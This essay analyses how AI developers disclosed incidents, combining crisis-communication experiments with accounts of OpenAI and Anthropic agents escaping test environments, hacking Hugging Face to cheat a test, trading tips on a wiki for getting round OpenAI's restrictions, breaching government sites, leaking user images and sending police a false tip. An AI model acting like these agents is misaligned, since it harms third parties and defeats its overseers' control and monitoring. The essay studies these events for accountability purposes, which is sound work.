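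Beldad, van Laar and Hegner examined the same question in *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018), with 273 Dutch participants. They varied who disclosed the crisis first, the company's reputation and the type of crisis. Among companies that reported their own crisis, participants trusted those with good reputations more and were more willing to buy from them. This doesn't contradict Fennis and Stroebe, because it compares where the companies ended up, not how much each gained by speaking first. The insurers in the table show the same pattern, at 3.01 for the good reputation and 2.60 for the poor one. The gain is more useful to managers in a crisis, who can choose whether to speak but can't choose their company's reputation.

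Lee's results are harder to reconcile with Fennis and Stroebe's. Lee found that disclosing bad news first works better for people who are strongly attached to the brand, and only if they don't notice an attempt to persuade them. Being attached to a brand you use is different from having read a few favourable headlines, so both findings could be right. If they are, a developer's regular users might give it more credit for an admission than people who merely think well of it.

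This evidence suggests that a distrusted company should speak first if the news is likely to come out anyway. An unknown company probably should too, since the largest effect on behaviour involved a drug company that the students had never heard of. Anthropic is similarly unknown to most Americans. The evidence on admired companies is thin, but none of these experiments showed that speaking first did them significant harm.

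### Product failures and moral failures

The type of failure may matter as well, but findings conflict on how. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type* (Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink, 2018) compared crises in which a product harmed people with crises in which the company had behaved immorally. Its 180 Dutch participants thought better of a brand that disclosed its own moral failure than of one whose moral failure was exposed by someone else. When the product had failed, it made no difference who disclosed it first. In *Should the shady steal thunder?*, published the same year and with two of the same authors, disclosing a product crisis first worked better than having it exposed.

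Neither result alone is enough to justify advising a company, because the two experiments had about 45 and 34 people per group, and interactions in samples of that size can easily arise by chance. Fennis and Stroebe found a benefit both for the drug with a side effect, which is a product failure, and for the insurer that cheated its customers, which is a moral one. An AI incident can be both. A model getting out of its test environment is a product failure, and it is also a moral failure if the company knew the environment was insecure and had told the public otherwise.

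### Saying why and how

In the first days of a crisis, a company may know little about what happened, and a detailed admission could turn out to be wrong. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues asked whether the company could instead say more about the admission itself, such as why it came forward or how it found the problem.

In one study's main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about Brian Wallace, a politician who had campaigned against corruption but whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. All of them read that he had returned the money, then rated him on a scale from 1 to 9.

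| How the students learned of the donation | Trustworthiness | Expertise | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| An oversight committee revealed it | 3.76 | 4.66 | 4.34 |
| Wallace admitted it | 4.75 | 5.40 | 4.90 |
| Wallace admitted it and explained why he was speaking out | 5.63 | 6.24 | 5.75 |
| Wallace admitted it and explained how his team had found it | 5.73 | 6.08 | 5.66 |
| Wallace admitted it and explained both | 5.58 | 6.08 | 5.69 |

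The second row shows the usual gain in trustworthiness when a company reports its own bad news first. Adding an explanation raised trustworthiness by almost as much again, but giving both explanations was no better than giving one.

The effects shrank when the researchers combined this experiment with five others, some of which used a doctor who had neglected a patient after surgery. Across all 1,573 students, either explanation still made the wrongdoer seem more trustworthy and slightly more credible (a correlation of .04 for credibility), but no more expert. The researchers report a correlation of .13 for trustworthiness, the same as for the basic benefit of speaking first, but the real figure is probably lower because the test statistic for the explanations was only about half as large as the one for speaking first. To their credit, they included the experiments that had not worked individually,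 which researchers often leave unpublished.

If the same is true of a developer, describing how it caught an escaped model could make it seem more honest but no better at containing models. The comparison is imperfect because Wallace was one man, not a company, and both of his explanations flattered him: he spoke out to keep the public's trust, and his team found the donation through an extensive investigation. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the truth may be less flattering, for instance if an employee threatened to go to the press or the company noticed the problem by luck.

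They also cite research by Krylova and others, which found that people who confess seem more credible when nobody else was likely to find out. A developer that reports a problem from a private test that only its own logs could reveal should therefore get more credit than one whose failure reached another company's systems. OpenAI disclosed a failure of the second kind on 21 July 2026, in which its models broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Buie-Moltz (2026) in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*.

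### What companies do when AI fails

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told the U.S. securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Securities law requires companies to disclose only what would matter to investors, so many of them may have had no duty to report anything. But the figure does suggest that companies rarely volunteer news of their own incidents.

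*What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of 1,060 AI incidents, found public statements by the party responsible in 541 of them, most issued by AI companies. The statements typically followed press attention, legal threats or a public backlash, so the companies were usually responding to bad news that was already out. Some promised to improve, while others tried to shift the blame. When Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash involving its autonomous driving system, for example, it released vehicle logs suggesting that the driver was at fault. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies real responses to AI incidents, has a category for avoidance and denial that includes long delays and deliberately keeping a known incident quiet.

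It is harder to establish which of these responses work. Prahl and Goh (2021), in *“Rogue machines” and crisis communication*, reviewed 23 AI failures, what the companies said afterwards and how the media covered them. They found that several of the usual crisis responses could be effective for AI, while others tended to fail. They also noticed a seemingly new strategy, in which companies took advantage of uncertainty about who is accountable for what an AI does.

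That strategy conflicts with an early and detailed admission, which usually makes it clearer who was responsible. A company that delays may therefore hope to avoid blame as well as keep the incident secret, since it may be blamed less the longer responsibility stays unclear. But Prahl and Goh's evidence comes from a small set of cases that became public, and the companies differed in much more than what they said. Some may have received favourable coverage simply because their failures were less serious.

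Companies also don't seem to get much credit for openness about AI in general. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most of them don't publicly acknowledge any. It concluded that those that do gain little and may even attract criticism, because disclosing AI risks is not yet the norm. The study covers risks rather than incidents, and listing possible problems is not a confession, so the surprise that helps an admission may be missing. Still, it describes a problem that the experiments leave out, which is that when hardly anyone reports, a company that does may look like the only one with something to report.

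### How far the experiments apply to AI developers

The experiments mostly compare admitting bad news with having someone else expose it, so the news comes out either way. A developer whose model misbehaved in a private test may expect that nobody will ever find out, so its choice is between admitting the problem and staying silent. The mock-jury studies did include a version without the damaging evidence, but this showed how much harm the evidence did, not whether a lawyer who could have hidden it should have disclosed it.

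In nearly all of these studies, participants also had no reason to doubt the facts. The students in Fennis and Stroebe's study read a news report that the drug caused headaches, and nothing in the report cast doubt on this. When an AI developer describes an internal test, readers have to decide whether to believe the admission before they can reward the company for making it.

The participants were often students who spent a few minutes on one story about a company that was invented or that they had just read about. Real audiences may have held a firm opinion for years, and Tao's experiments suggest that such opinions change how people react to a crisis. Employees, journalists and regulators will also examine an announcement much more closely than a student would. Fennis and Stroebe think an admission works best as a simple signal for people who aren't scrutinising the news, and may do less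 for those with a direct stake in the company. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western settings and concluded that culture might matter too, which is relevant to AI developers because they make their announcements to the whole world at once.

The most important difference from the experiments is probably that real admissions come in instalments. In the experiments, a company says what it did and nothing more comes out. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues note that crisis advisers often hold back details early on because they may have to correct them later. Suppose a developer announces that its model read files on one outside machine, and two weeks later the owner of another machine finds that the model had been there as well. The developer was the first to report only one of the two incidents. Readers also have a new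 reason to doubt the first announcement, because they can't tell whether the company left out the second machine or hadn't yet found it.

Waiting until the investigation is complete would avoid this, but it gives others time to break the news. A company could instead announce what it knows, say which logs it has yet to check and promise a date for the next report. *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (2021), a study of Korean consumers, also stresses transparent communication and follow-up actions. Promising a date is risky, though, because if the developer misses it, critics can report a second failure without needing access to the logs.

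## What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, and when

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems or used them without permission. In most cases the companies were testing or training the models as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. The first disclosure came sometimes from the company and sometimes from a victim, a group of researchers or a prime minister. The sequence is therefore a real but imperfect check on the experiments about stealing thunder.

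The table lists the incidents with the clearest dates.

| What the models got into | When | Who told the public first | What the company knew by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets | July | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, but some staff had seen related behaviour in late May |
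| Three organisations (Claude models) | April onwards | Anthropic, 30 July | Anthropic had found all three by 24 July |
| A German wiki | 24 May to 22 June | Outside researchers and Reuters, 4 September | Someone at OpenAI had apparently visited the wiki from 21 June |
| An Australian government health portal | 18 June | Australia's prime minister, 23 September | OpenAI had told the government, almost three months after the break-in |
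| A fourth Claude incident | January | Anthropic, September | Anthropic had found it in August |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its models were responsible. During a test of their hacking ability, the models had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

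The victim therefore reported the breach first, and OpenAI was the first to say who had caused it. None of the experiments covers that combination. OpenAI came forward quickly, a day after it made the connection. But Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI, so this is weaker evidence of honesty than an admission that nobody could have forced.

OpenAI titled its announcement *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. Someone who read only the title would learn that the two companies were working together, but not that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. But OpenAI attributed the breach to its models in the second sentence of the text and called the incident unprecedented. It also included a friendly statement from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, which probably helped its credibility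 more than anything it could have said about itself.

Admitting the breach also exposed OpenAI to a new accusation. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the model seemed to have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI had promised to put certain safeguards in place before developing such a model further. On 28 July it said it would review the incident under that policy after finishing its investigation.

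More details followed within a week. According to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), the technology chief of Modal Labs, a cloud company, said on 28 July that an OpenAI agent had also hacked one of its customers. The same day, OpenAI added to its announcement that the models had broken into four accounts on other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests.

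On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in which it called the incident a "warning shot". The new information was mostly about what its staff had missed. In late May, a team had seen agents exchanging messages and going online without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes how a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and the staff on call decided that the test could go on. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July after the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people leading the response did not know the significance of what the team had seen in May. They made repairs and the tests resumed. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

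In Coombs's theory, this moved the incident from an accident towards a preventable failure. In July OpenAI had emphasized models that found a flaw nobody knew about, but in August it partly emphasized people who had seen warnings and carried on. The admission hurt OpenAI's reputation for competence, but it is better evidence of integrity than its July disclosure, because outsiders would have had trouble finding out about an internal alert. They might have learned of it eventually, since Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that week and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

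OpenAI seems not to have known in the days after the breach that it was the attacker. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. Asking would have been a great risk if OpenAI had known it was responsible. OpenAI's statement in July that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" was accurate, but the discovery came on 19 July, about a week after the worst of the attack and three days after Hugging Face had made it public.

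### Anthropic reviews its own tests

Anthropic started looking for similar incidents two days after OpenAI's admission. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, that it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. It stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of the review, found three incidents by the second, and notified the three affected organisations on 27 July.

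In the most serious incident, a model broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target of its test and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In the third, a model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it identified the company as real.

Anthropic's disclosure comes closest to what researchers call stealing thunder, because the company spoke before anyone else. It had reached two of the three organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything, so the public might never have known if Anthropic had kept quiet. Since confessions seem to count for more when exposure was unlikely, Anthropic should have earned more credit than OpenAI.

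However, OpenAI's admission had made it less damaging for Anthropic to make its own. Anyone who read about Hugging Face could ask whether other developers had the same problem, and people who had just heard about a larger attack were likely to find Anthropic's incidents less shocking. The programmer Willison (2026) responded to the report with "It happened again!" and called the incidents similar but "less impressive". Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing, then listed differences between the two cases, including that it had found the incidents itself and that its models had gone through an open connection instead of breaking out.

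Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software set up around a model for the test). It had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests. The models therefore mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

Anthropic accepted blame for the test setup and put little of it on the model. A company known for trying to build well-behaved models has less to lose from a badly configured test than from a badly behaved model, even though Coombs's theory counts human error as preventable.

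In September, Anthropic largely withdrew that explanation in a follow-up assessment. Its researchers had rerun the model that published the malicious software, starting from points partway through its test, and changed what it saw to make the outside world look more obviously real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that it had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. In hindsight, they wrote, "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

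They also reported a fourth incident, from January, which the July search had missed. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic blamed both mistakes partly on its wish to disclose quickly. The experiments leave out this choice between speed and accuracy. Anthropic's decision seems defensible, since the alternative was to leave the public uninformed until September, but the error favoured Anthropic. On 30 July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated the explanation that the setup had led the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise. If an announcement makes people less interested in later bad news, as Claeys and colleagues found, many readers of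 the July coverage probably never learned that Anthropic had changed its mind.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so the misunderstanding with Irregular could not explain that case. Meta also said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that its models had hacked real systems during testing, so by late August a developer that admitted such an incident no longer looked like the only one to have had one.

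### The German wiki

On 4 September, Reuters published *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter's article about a report by outside researchers. OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a little-used German wiki for programmers, where they swapped answers to their tasks and advice on getting round OpenAI's restrictions. The researchers, some of them from the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had found the edits in late August by searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents.

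This time OpenAI did not speak first, though there was evidence that it could have. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The wiki's records suggest that someone at the company knew earlier. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that visitors from OpenAI's network, browsing as a person would, first appeared on 21 June and that the agents stopped editing the next day, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI's August report describes the same gap between what a team had noticed in May and what the people in charge understood in July.

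Four people also told Reuters that others inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. It said the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in the Hugging Face report. It also said the company had acted in good faith. Its spokesperson complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to show the company their findings before publication.

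OpenAI confirmed the "wiki incident" the next day and explained why it had not reported it. It said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications, whereas the Hugging Face attack was a security breach and went through the usual process for breaches. It considered the wiki another example of behaviour it had already documented. OpenAI also said that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting such cases, and promised to publish a framework within weeks. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing misalignment incidents.

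The lack of a disclosure standard is a credible defence for OpenAI. The company had signed a European code of practice with reporting deadlines, but those deadlines do not cover this kind of event (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*). No U.S. law required a report either. If a company has no rule for which odd behaviour to publish, its staff may well treat an episode as research without anyone deciding to hide it.

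But a missing standard can't explain why a company would decline to answer a direct question. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI in writing whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said that OpenAI refused to answer. OpenAI sent the European Commission a report on the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it received the report.

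The distinction between research and security also left out the most informative fact about the wiki, which is that its agents had ordinary web-search tasks. The Hugging Face attack had happened in a test that asked models to hack, so a reader could take it as a hacking exercise that went too far. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that such behaviour may not be confined to hacking tests. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) made the same point, called the decision not to disclose "a very, very bad call" and accused OpenAI of trying to downplay the matter. Whatever its intent, OpenAI withheld evidence that weakened the most reassuring explanation of the Hugging Face attack.

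The wiki also made OpenAI's silence less reassuring because, as in the hypothetical example of the candid and secretive companies, silence is weaker evidence that nothing has gone wrong when a company tends to keep things quiet. Readers who had thought OpenAI candid until September now had reason to reconsider everything it had not mentioned. Volunteers evidently did so, and *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described their further finds only five days after the Reuters article.

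### Australia, leaked images and a pause

On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), the agent broke in on 18 June while researching public spending on medicines during an internal exercise at OpenAI. OpenAI's agents did not reach anyone's medical records. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that Albanese said the government had heard nothing for almost three months.

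Two days later OpenAI announced that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that OpenAI also disclosed dozens of incidents affecting other organisations. Constantin (2026) adds in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that the agents had read data from the U.S. Census Bureau and reposted data from the securities regulator. OpenAI paused training and said its review would take months.

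OpenAI reported the image leak itself, but there is little sign that this helped. Axios headlined it as the "latest security episode", and Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, treated it as one of two alarming reports about OpenAI that day. The coverage made the leak one more incident in a series, as the Velcro effect would predict. The leak was also worse news for ordinary users than the earlier incidents, which had harmed other organisations, because it involved their own pictures. OpenAI declined to say whether the images were AI-generated or identified real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. It may have had good privacy reasons, but Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues' results suggest that an admission earns more trust when the wrongdoer explains more.

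On 29 September OpenAI apologised to Australia, admitting that it had mishandled its response and should have notified the government sooner. It promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force (The Straits Times, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, 2026). It later told an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

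The apology and the money fit Coombs's advice for a preventable failure. But they came after the prime minister had broken the news, so they could do little to show that OpenAI would have come forward on its own. OpenAI had explained its silence about the wiki by saying there was no standard. It did not need a standard to see that it should tell a government about a break-in at that government's portal, and its apology effectively conceded this.

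### Anthropic's October report

In October Anthropic published another report, on less serious conduct. During a test, its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder case, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). Other models submitted forms they should not have, including 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which officials did not process. Some cases involved federal, state and local government websites, which Anthropic did not name.

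Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and told every agency involved, and that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It also turned off live internet access for its internal tests. The White House then said AI companies must notify anyone their models affect. Stan writes that the police department also disclosed the tip, but doesn't say whether it did so before Anthropic. Stan also doesn't say when Anthropic discovered the tip, so readers can't tell from that account whether the company was quicker than OpenAI had been with Australia.

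The claim of minimal impact is probably fair for the visa forms, which led to nothing. It is less convincing for the police tip, because detectives may spend time on a false lead and a person could be prosecuted for making a false report. Anthropic called these events unintended actions, and Stan called them misbehaviour.

### When the clock starts

Critics accused OpenAI of being slow, and OpenAI could answer that it had admitted the Hugging Face attack within a day. Both are accurate, because each measures the delay from a different starting point. The table shows how many days passed before each company's first public admission.

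| Incident | Counting from | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | OpenAI connects the attack to its models, 20 July | 1 |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | A monitoring tool flags related activity, 27 June | 24 |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | A team first sees agents online without permission, late May | About 55 |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Visitors from OpenAI's network appear, 21 June | 76 |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Anthropic has found all three incidents, 24 July | 6 |
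| Three organisations (Anthropic) | The earliest incident, in April | 91 to 120 |

Anthropic looks quick to disclose if one counts from when it discovered the incidents, but slow if one counts from when they happened. It already had the records of those tests but didn't examine them for this problem until OpenAI's announcement prompted it to. The incident it reported in September had been in its records since January.

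Judging companies by how quickly they report what they know favors those that look less for incidents, because they know less. A developer with poor monitoring could truthfully say that it had reported every incident within a day of finding it. Counting from the date of the incident avoids this, but it penalizes companies for problems they could not reasonably have noticed and for uncovering old ones. OpenAI's 27 June alert is an intermediate case, because its staff had the information but misjudged it. That is a failure of competence more than of honesty.

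The Australian case and the wiki are more damaging to OpenAI's integrity than the Hugging Face attack, because in both someone at the company evidently knew for a time while outsiders with a stake in the matter did not. OpenAI admits this about the Australian case but disputes parts of the account of the wiki. It did not say in its public statement when it had learned of the wiki edits.

### True statements that covered little ground

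Both companies made reassuring statements that later news made look less reassuring, although none of them was necessarily false.

On 28 July, OpenAI wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. This mattered because OpenAI was then seeking the U.S. government's approval to release its most powerful model. A month later, the technical report revealed that a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release, had gained unauthorised access to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The earlier statement was only about Hugging Face, and OpenAI may not have known about the other model at the time.

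In the same update, OpenAI said that it had found no other activity as severe or as large in scale as the Hugging Face attack. The public then learned of the wiki, the Australian portal and the dozens of other incidents, each arguably less severe. On 26 August OpenAI said that the July events had not affected its customers' data. On 25 September it announced that its agents had leaked customers' images, though that leak may have been unrelated to the July events.

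Anthropic said in September that its search of 481 million records had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". In October, it reported incidents involving a false police tip, visa forms and government websites.

A company can truthfully say that it has found nothing as severe whether it has had no lesser incidents or fifty. If it is equally likely to say so in either case, the statement is not evidence about lesser incidents. It is still useful evidence that there was no second attack on the scale of the one on Hugging Face. Readers who took it to mean that the matter was nearly closed drew a conclusion that the companies had not stated, though the companies must have known that many people would.

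### How people reacted to the two companies

Criticism of OpenAI was much harsher in September than in July. In July it was mostly about safety, such as whether the model had passed a danger threshold. After the wiki, critics also questioned OpenAI's good faith, including in its earlier actions.

OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to review the Hugging Face attack, covering the events of 7 to 13 July. When they published a 91-page report in August, METR thanked OpenAI for about 1,300 records of the agents' activity and said this set an "excellent precedent". Casar had already objected to the review's narrow scope. In Nolan's article on the wiki, the policy researcher Peter Wildeford said OpenAI's terms had made a truly independent investigation impossible, and compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. The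 review had not changed, but the wiki had given people a reason to suspect the limits OpenAI had put on it.

Mowshowitz's post gave OpenAI a "final warning" to reveal anything else it was holding back, and said that further concealment would bring a much angrier response. This is close to a written version of the Velcro effect, because the next offence would count for more. The warning also gives OpenAI a reason to disclose everything at once, which the image leak and the dozens of incidents announced on 25 September may partly reflect.

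Reactions to Anthropic were milder than those to OpenAI, and the criticisms were different. The strongest criticism of Anthropic's July wording came from its own September assessment. Anthropic agreed to give METR eight weeks to investigate, with the option of more, and access beyond the period of the incidents. It had the advantage of having already seen what people disliked about OpenAI's terms. Some people also suspect that both companies have advertising or political reasons for describing their models as dangerous.

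Anthropic may have gotten a milder reception because it spoke first, as the experiments predict, but the evidence also fits several other explanations.

The attack on Hugging Face was more serious than any of the Claude incidents. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part and ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, while each Claude incident involved a single model working alone. OpenAI also had more incidents to explain, and it disclosed first, in July, when the idea of an AI company's models attacking another company was new. Anthropic's report came nine days later, after people had had time to get used to the idea.

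The companies' earlier reputations also differed, and far more Americans had an opinion of OpenAI than of Anthropic. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have made its failures more disappointing, but the factors that made those failures look smaller could have hidden this effect. The reactions above come mostly from journalists, researchers and politicians, who follow the field closely. In the August poll of young Americans, taken after both companies had made their admissions, distrust of Amodei was slightly higher than distrust of Altman. The poll did not ask about the incidents, and a single poll can't show whether they changed anyone's mind.

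Finally, outsiders had a better chance of catching OpenAI. Its agents wrote thousands of messages on public web pages, where anyone willing to search could find them. Anthropic's models mostly left traces in private systems, and the organisations it reached had not noticed them. If Claude models had used a public wiki, researchers might have exposed Anthropic as well, and OpenAI might still be deciding whether to disclose anything if its agents had kept to private databases.

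## Why some admissions of danger are taken for advertising or strategy

When an AI developer admits that its model broke into another company's systems, it also tells customers that the model is good at breaking into systems. Security firms and governments will pay for that skill, and investors may take it as a sign that the developer is ahead of its rivals. By contrast, a carmaker that recalls a car for faulty brakes gains nothing from the fault, so buyers have little reason to think the company invented it.

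The main explanation for why admitting bad news helps a company is that the admission seems to go against its interest. But if people think the company benefits from the news, the admission gives them no reason to conclude that it is honest.

### What only an honest company would add

Economists call an action a signal when it shows others something about a person or company because a different sort of person or company would find it too hard to copy. Michael Spence's classic example, from the 1970s, is education. A degree can show employers that a worker is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able workers find it harder to get one.

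The same reasoning applies to a warning about AI. The table gives invented values for what two hypothetical companies gain or lose. One had a serious incident and describes it honestly, and the other had a trivial incident and wants attention.

| | Honest company | Self-promoting company |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity for having a powerful model | +10 | +10 |
| Worry among customers and regulators | −4 | −4 |
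| **Total for a vague warning** | +6 | +6 |
| Risk of exposure if it adds details that others can check | 0 | −15 |
| **Total for a detailed warning** | +6 | −9 |

The −15 is the expected loss from a 50% chance of losing 30 if somebody finds that the details are false. Both companies gain from a vague warning, so the audience can't tell from it whether the company is honest. Only the honest company gains from a detailed warning.

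| Subject | What either company might say | What the self-promoting one would tend to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The event | Our model got into a real system | Names, dates and technical traces that the victim can compare with its own records |
| The model's skill | It worked fast and almost alone | How often it failed and how much people helped it |
| The company's conduct | We acted as soon as we knew | Warnings that its staff missed |
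| The future | Everyone should take this seriously | A delay or pause that loses it money |

An honest company can also have good reasons to leave checkable details out of an admission of danger. The victim may want privacy, or the details may help other attackers. Suppose that 60% of honest companies give checkable details and 5% of self-promoting ones do, and that a reader initially thinks the two kinds of company are equally likely. Giving details raises the reader's estimate of the probability that the company is honest to 92%, and omitting them lowers it to 30%. A vague admission is therefore a reason for doubt, but a much weaker one than critics often claim.

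### When the audience notices a motive

Lee's 2016 experiment comes closest to testing how suspicion affects an admission. Lee found that speaking first helped a company only when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Mock trials in which the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic to jurors had a similar result.

When participants were aware of the motive to persuade, the benefit disappeared, but Lee did not report that the admission backfired. A company suspected of this motive may therefore fare the same as if a journalist had broken the story. Critics of AI developers often make a harsher accusation, that the company is glad of the bad news, and the experiment doesn't show how people react to that. They also tend to make it within hours, so few readers who follow the field will encounter an AI company's admission without the suspicion that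 removed the benefit in Lee's experiment.

### GPT-2

People suspected that AI developers' warnings were advertising before ChatGPT existed. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a short prompt with fluent text. OpenAI published a small version and withheld the largest, saying that people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive writing in bulk. Headlines described an AI too dangerous to release. Many researchers objected that the danger was speculative and that they couldn't check OpenAI's claims without the model. Some thought OpenAI had withheld it to get press coverage.

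OpenAI replied that the decision was an experiment, that it wasn't sure the decision was right, and that AI researchers would eventually need norms about what to publish. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two students at Brown University had already built and published a copy of similar size.

Withholding GPT-2 lost OpenAI some goodwill among researchers, who were used to sharing models. It cost little money because OpenAI had no product to delay, so it was a weaker signal of concern than postponing a launch would be today. The harmless release doesn't show that the worry was insincere, since a precaution can be honest and unnecessary. But it gave critics an example to cite whenever a developer called its own model dangerous. Some of the people behind these warnings were also the same. Dario Amodei, then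 OpenAI's research director, and Jack Clark, then its policy director, went on to co-found Anthropic.

### Anthropic's report on AI-run espionage

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a group that had tricked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. It said that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

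The same text included a case for buying Claude. Anthropic argued that the abilities the attackers used also make Claude "crucial for cyber defense", and said its own investigators had relied on Claude to analyse the attack. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, pointed out that the hackers' choice of Claude over a Chinese model also made Anthropic look like the leader. Jones thought that Anthropic's habit of publishing alarming findings had improved its reputation for transparency, so the admissions had not hurt the company. Jones also cited research suggesting that repeated or vague disclosures can make consumers sceptical.

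Security specialists complained more specifically that Anthropic's report left out indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has targeted them, and reports on hacking campaigns usually include them. The researcher Kevin Beaumont said the report therefore contained nothing defenders could act on, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The Stack pointed to a report the month before by the security firm Volexity, about a different group with suspected Chinese links that used AI, which did include them. In terms of the signalling argument, Anthropic had left out the details that were easiest to check.

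Jacob Klein, who led Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to give them to the general public. Sharing them would be evidence that the attack was real, because a company that had invented it would be unlikely to give the indicators to people able to expose the invention. But readers had to take Klein's word that the company had shared them, and organisations that didn't receive them still couldn't use them to check their own networks.

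Klein also called the operation "not fully automatic", whereas the announcement had described an attack "without substantial human intervention". People had built the framework that directed Claude, which was the hardest part, and a person reviewed Claude's findings before it moved from scanning to attacking. Both descriptions can fit the same events, but the announcement's was more impressive and drew the headlines.

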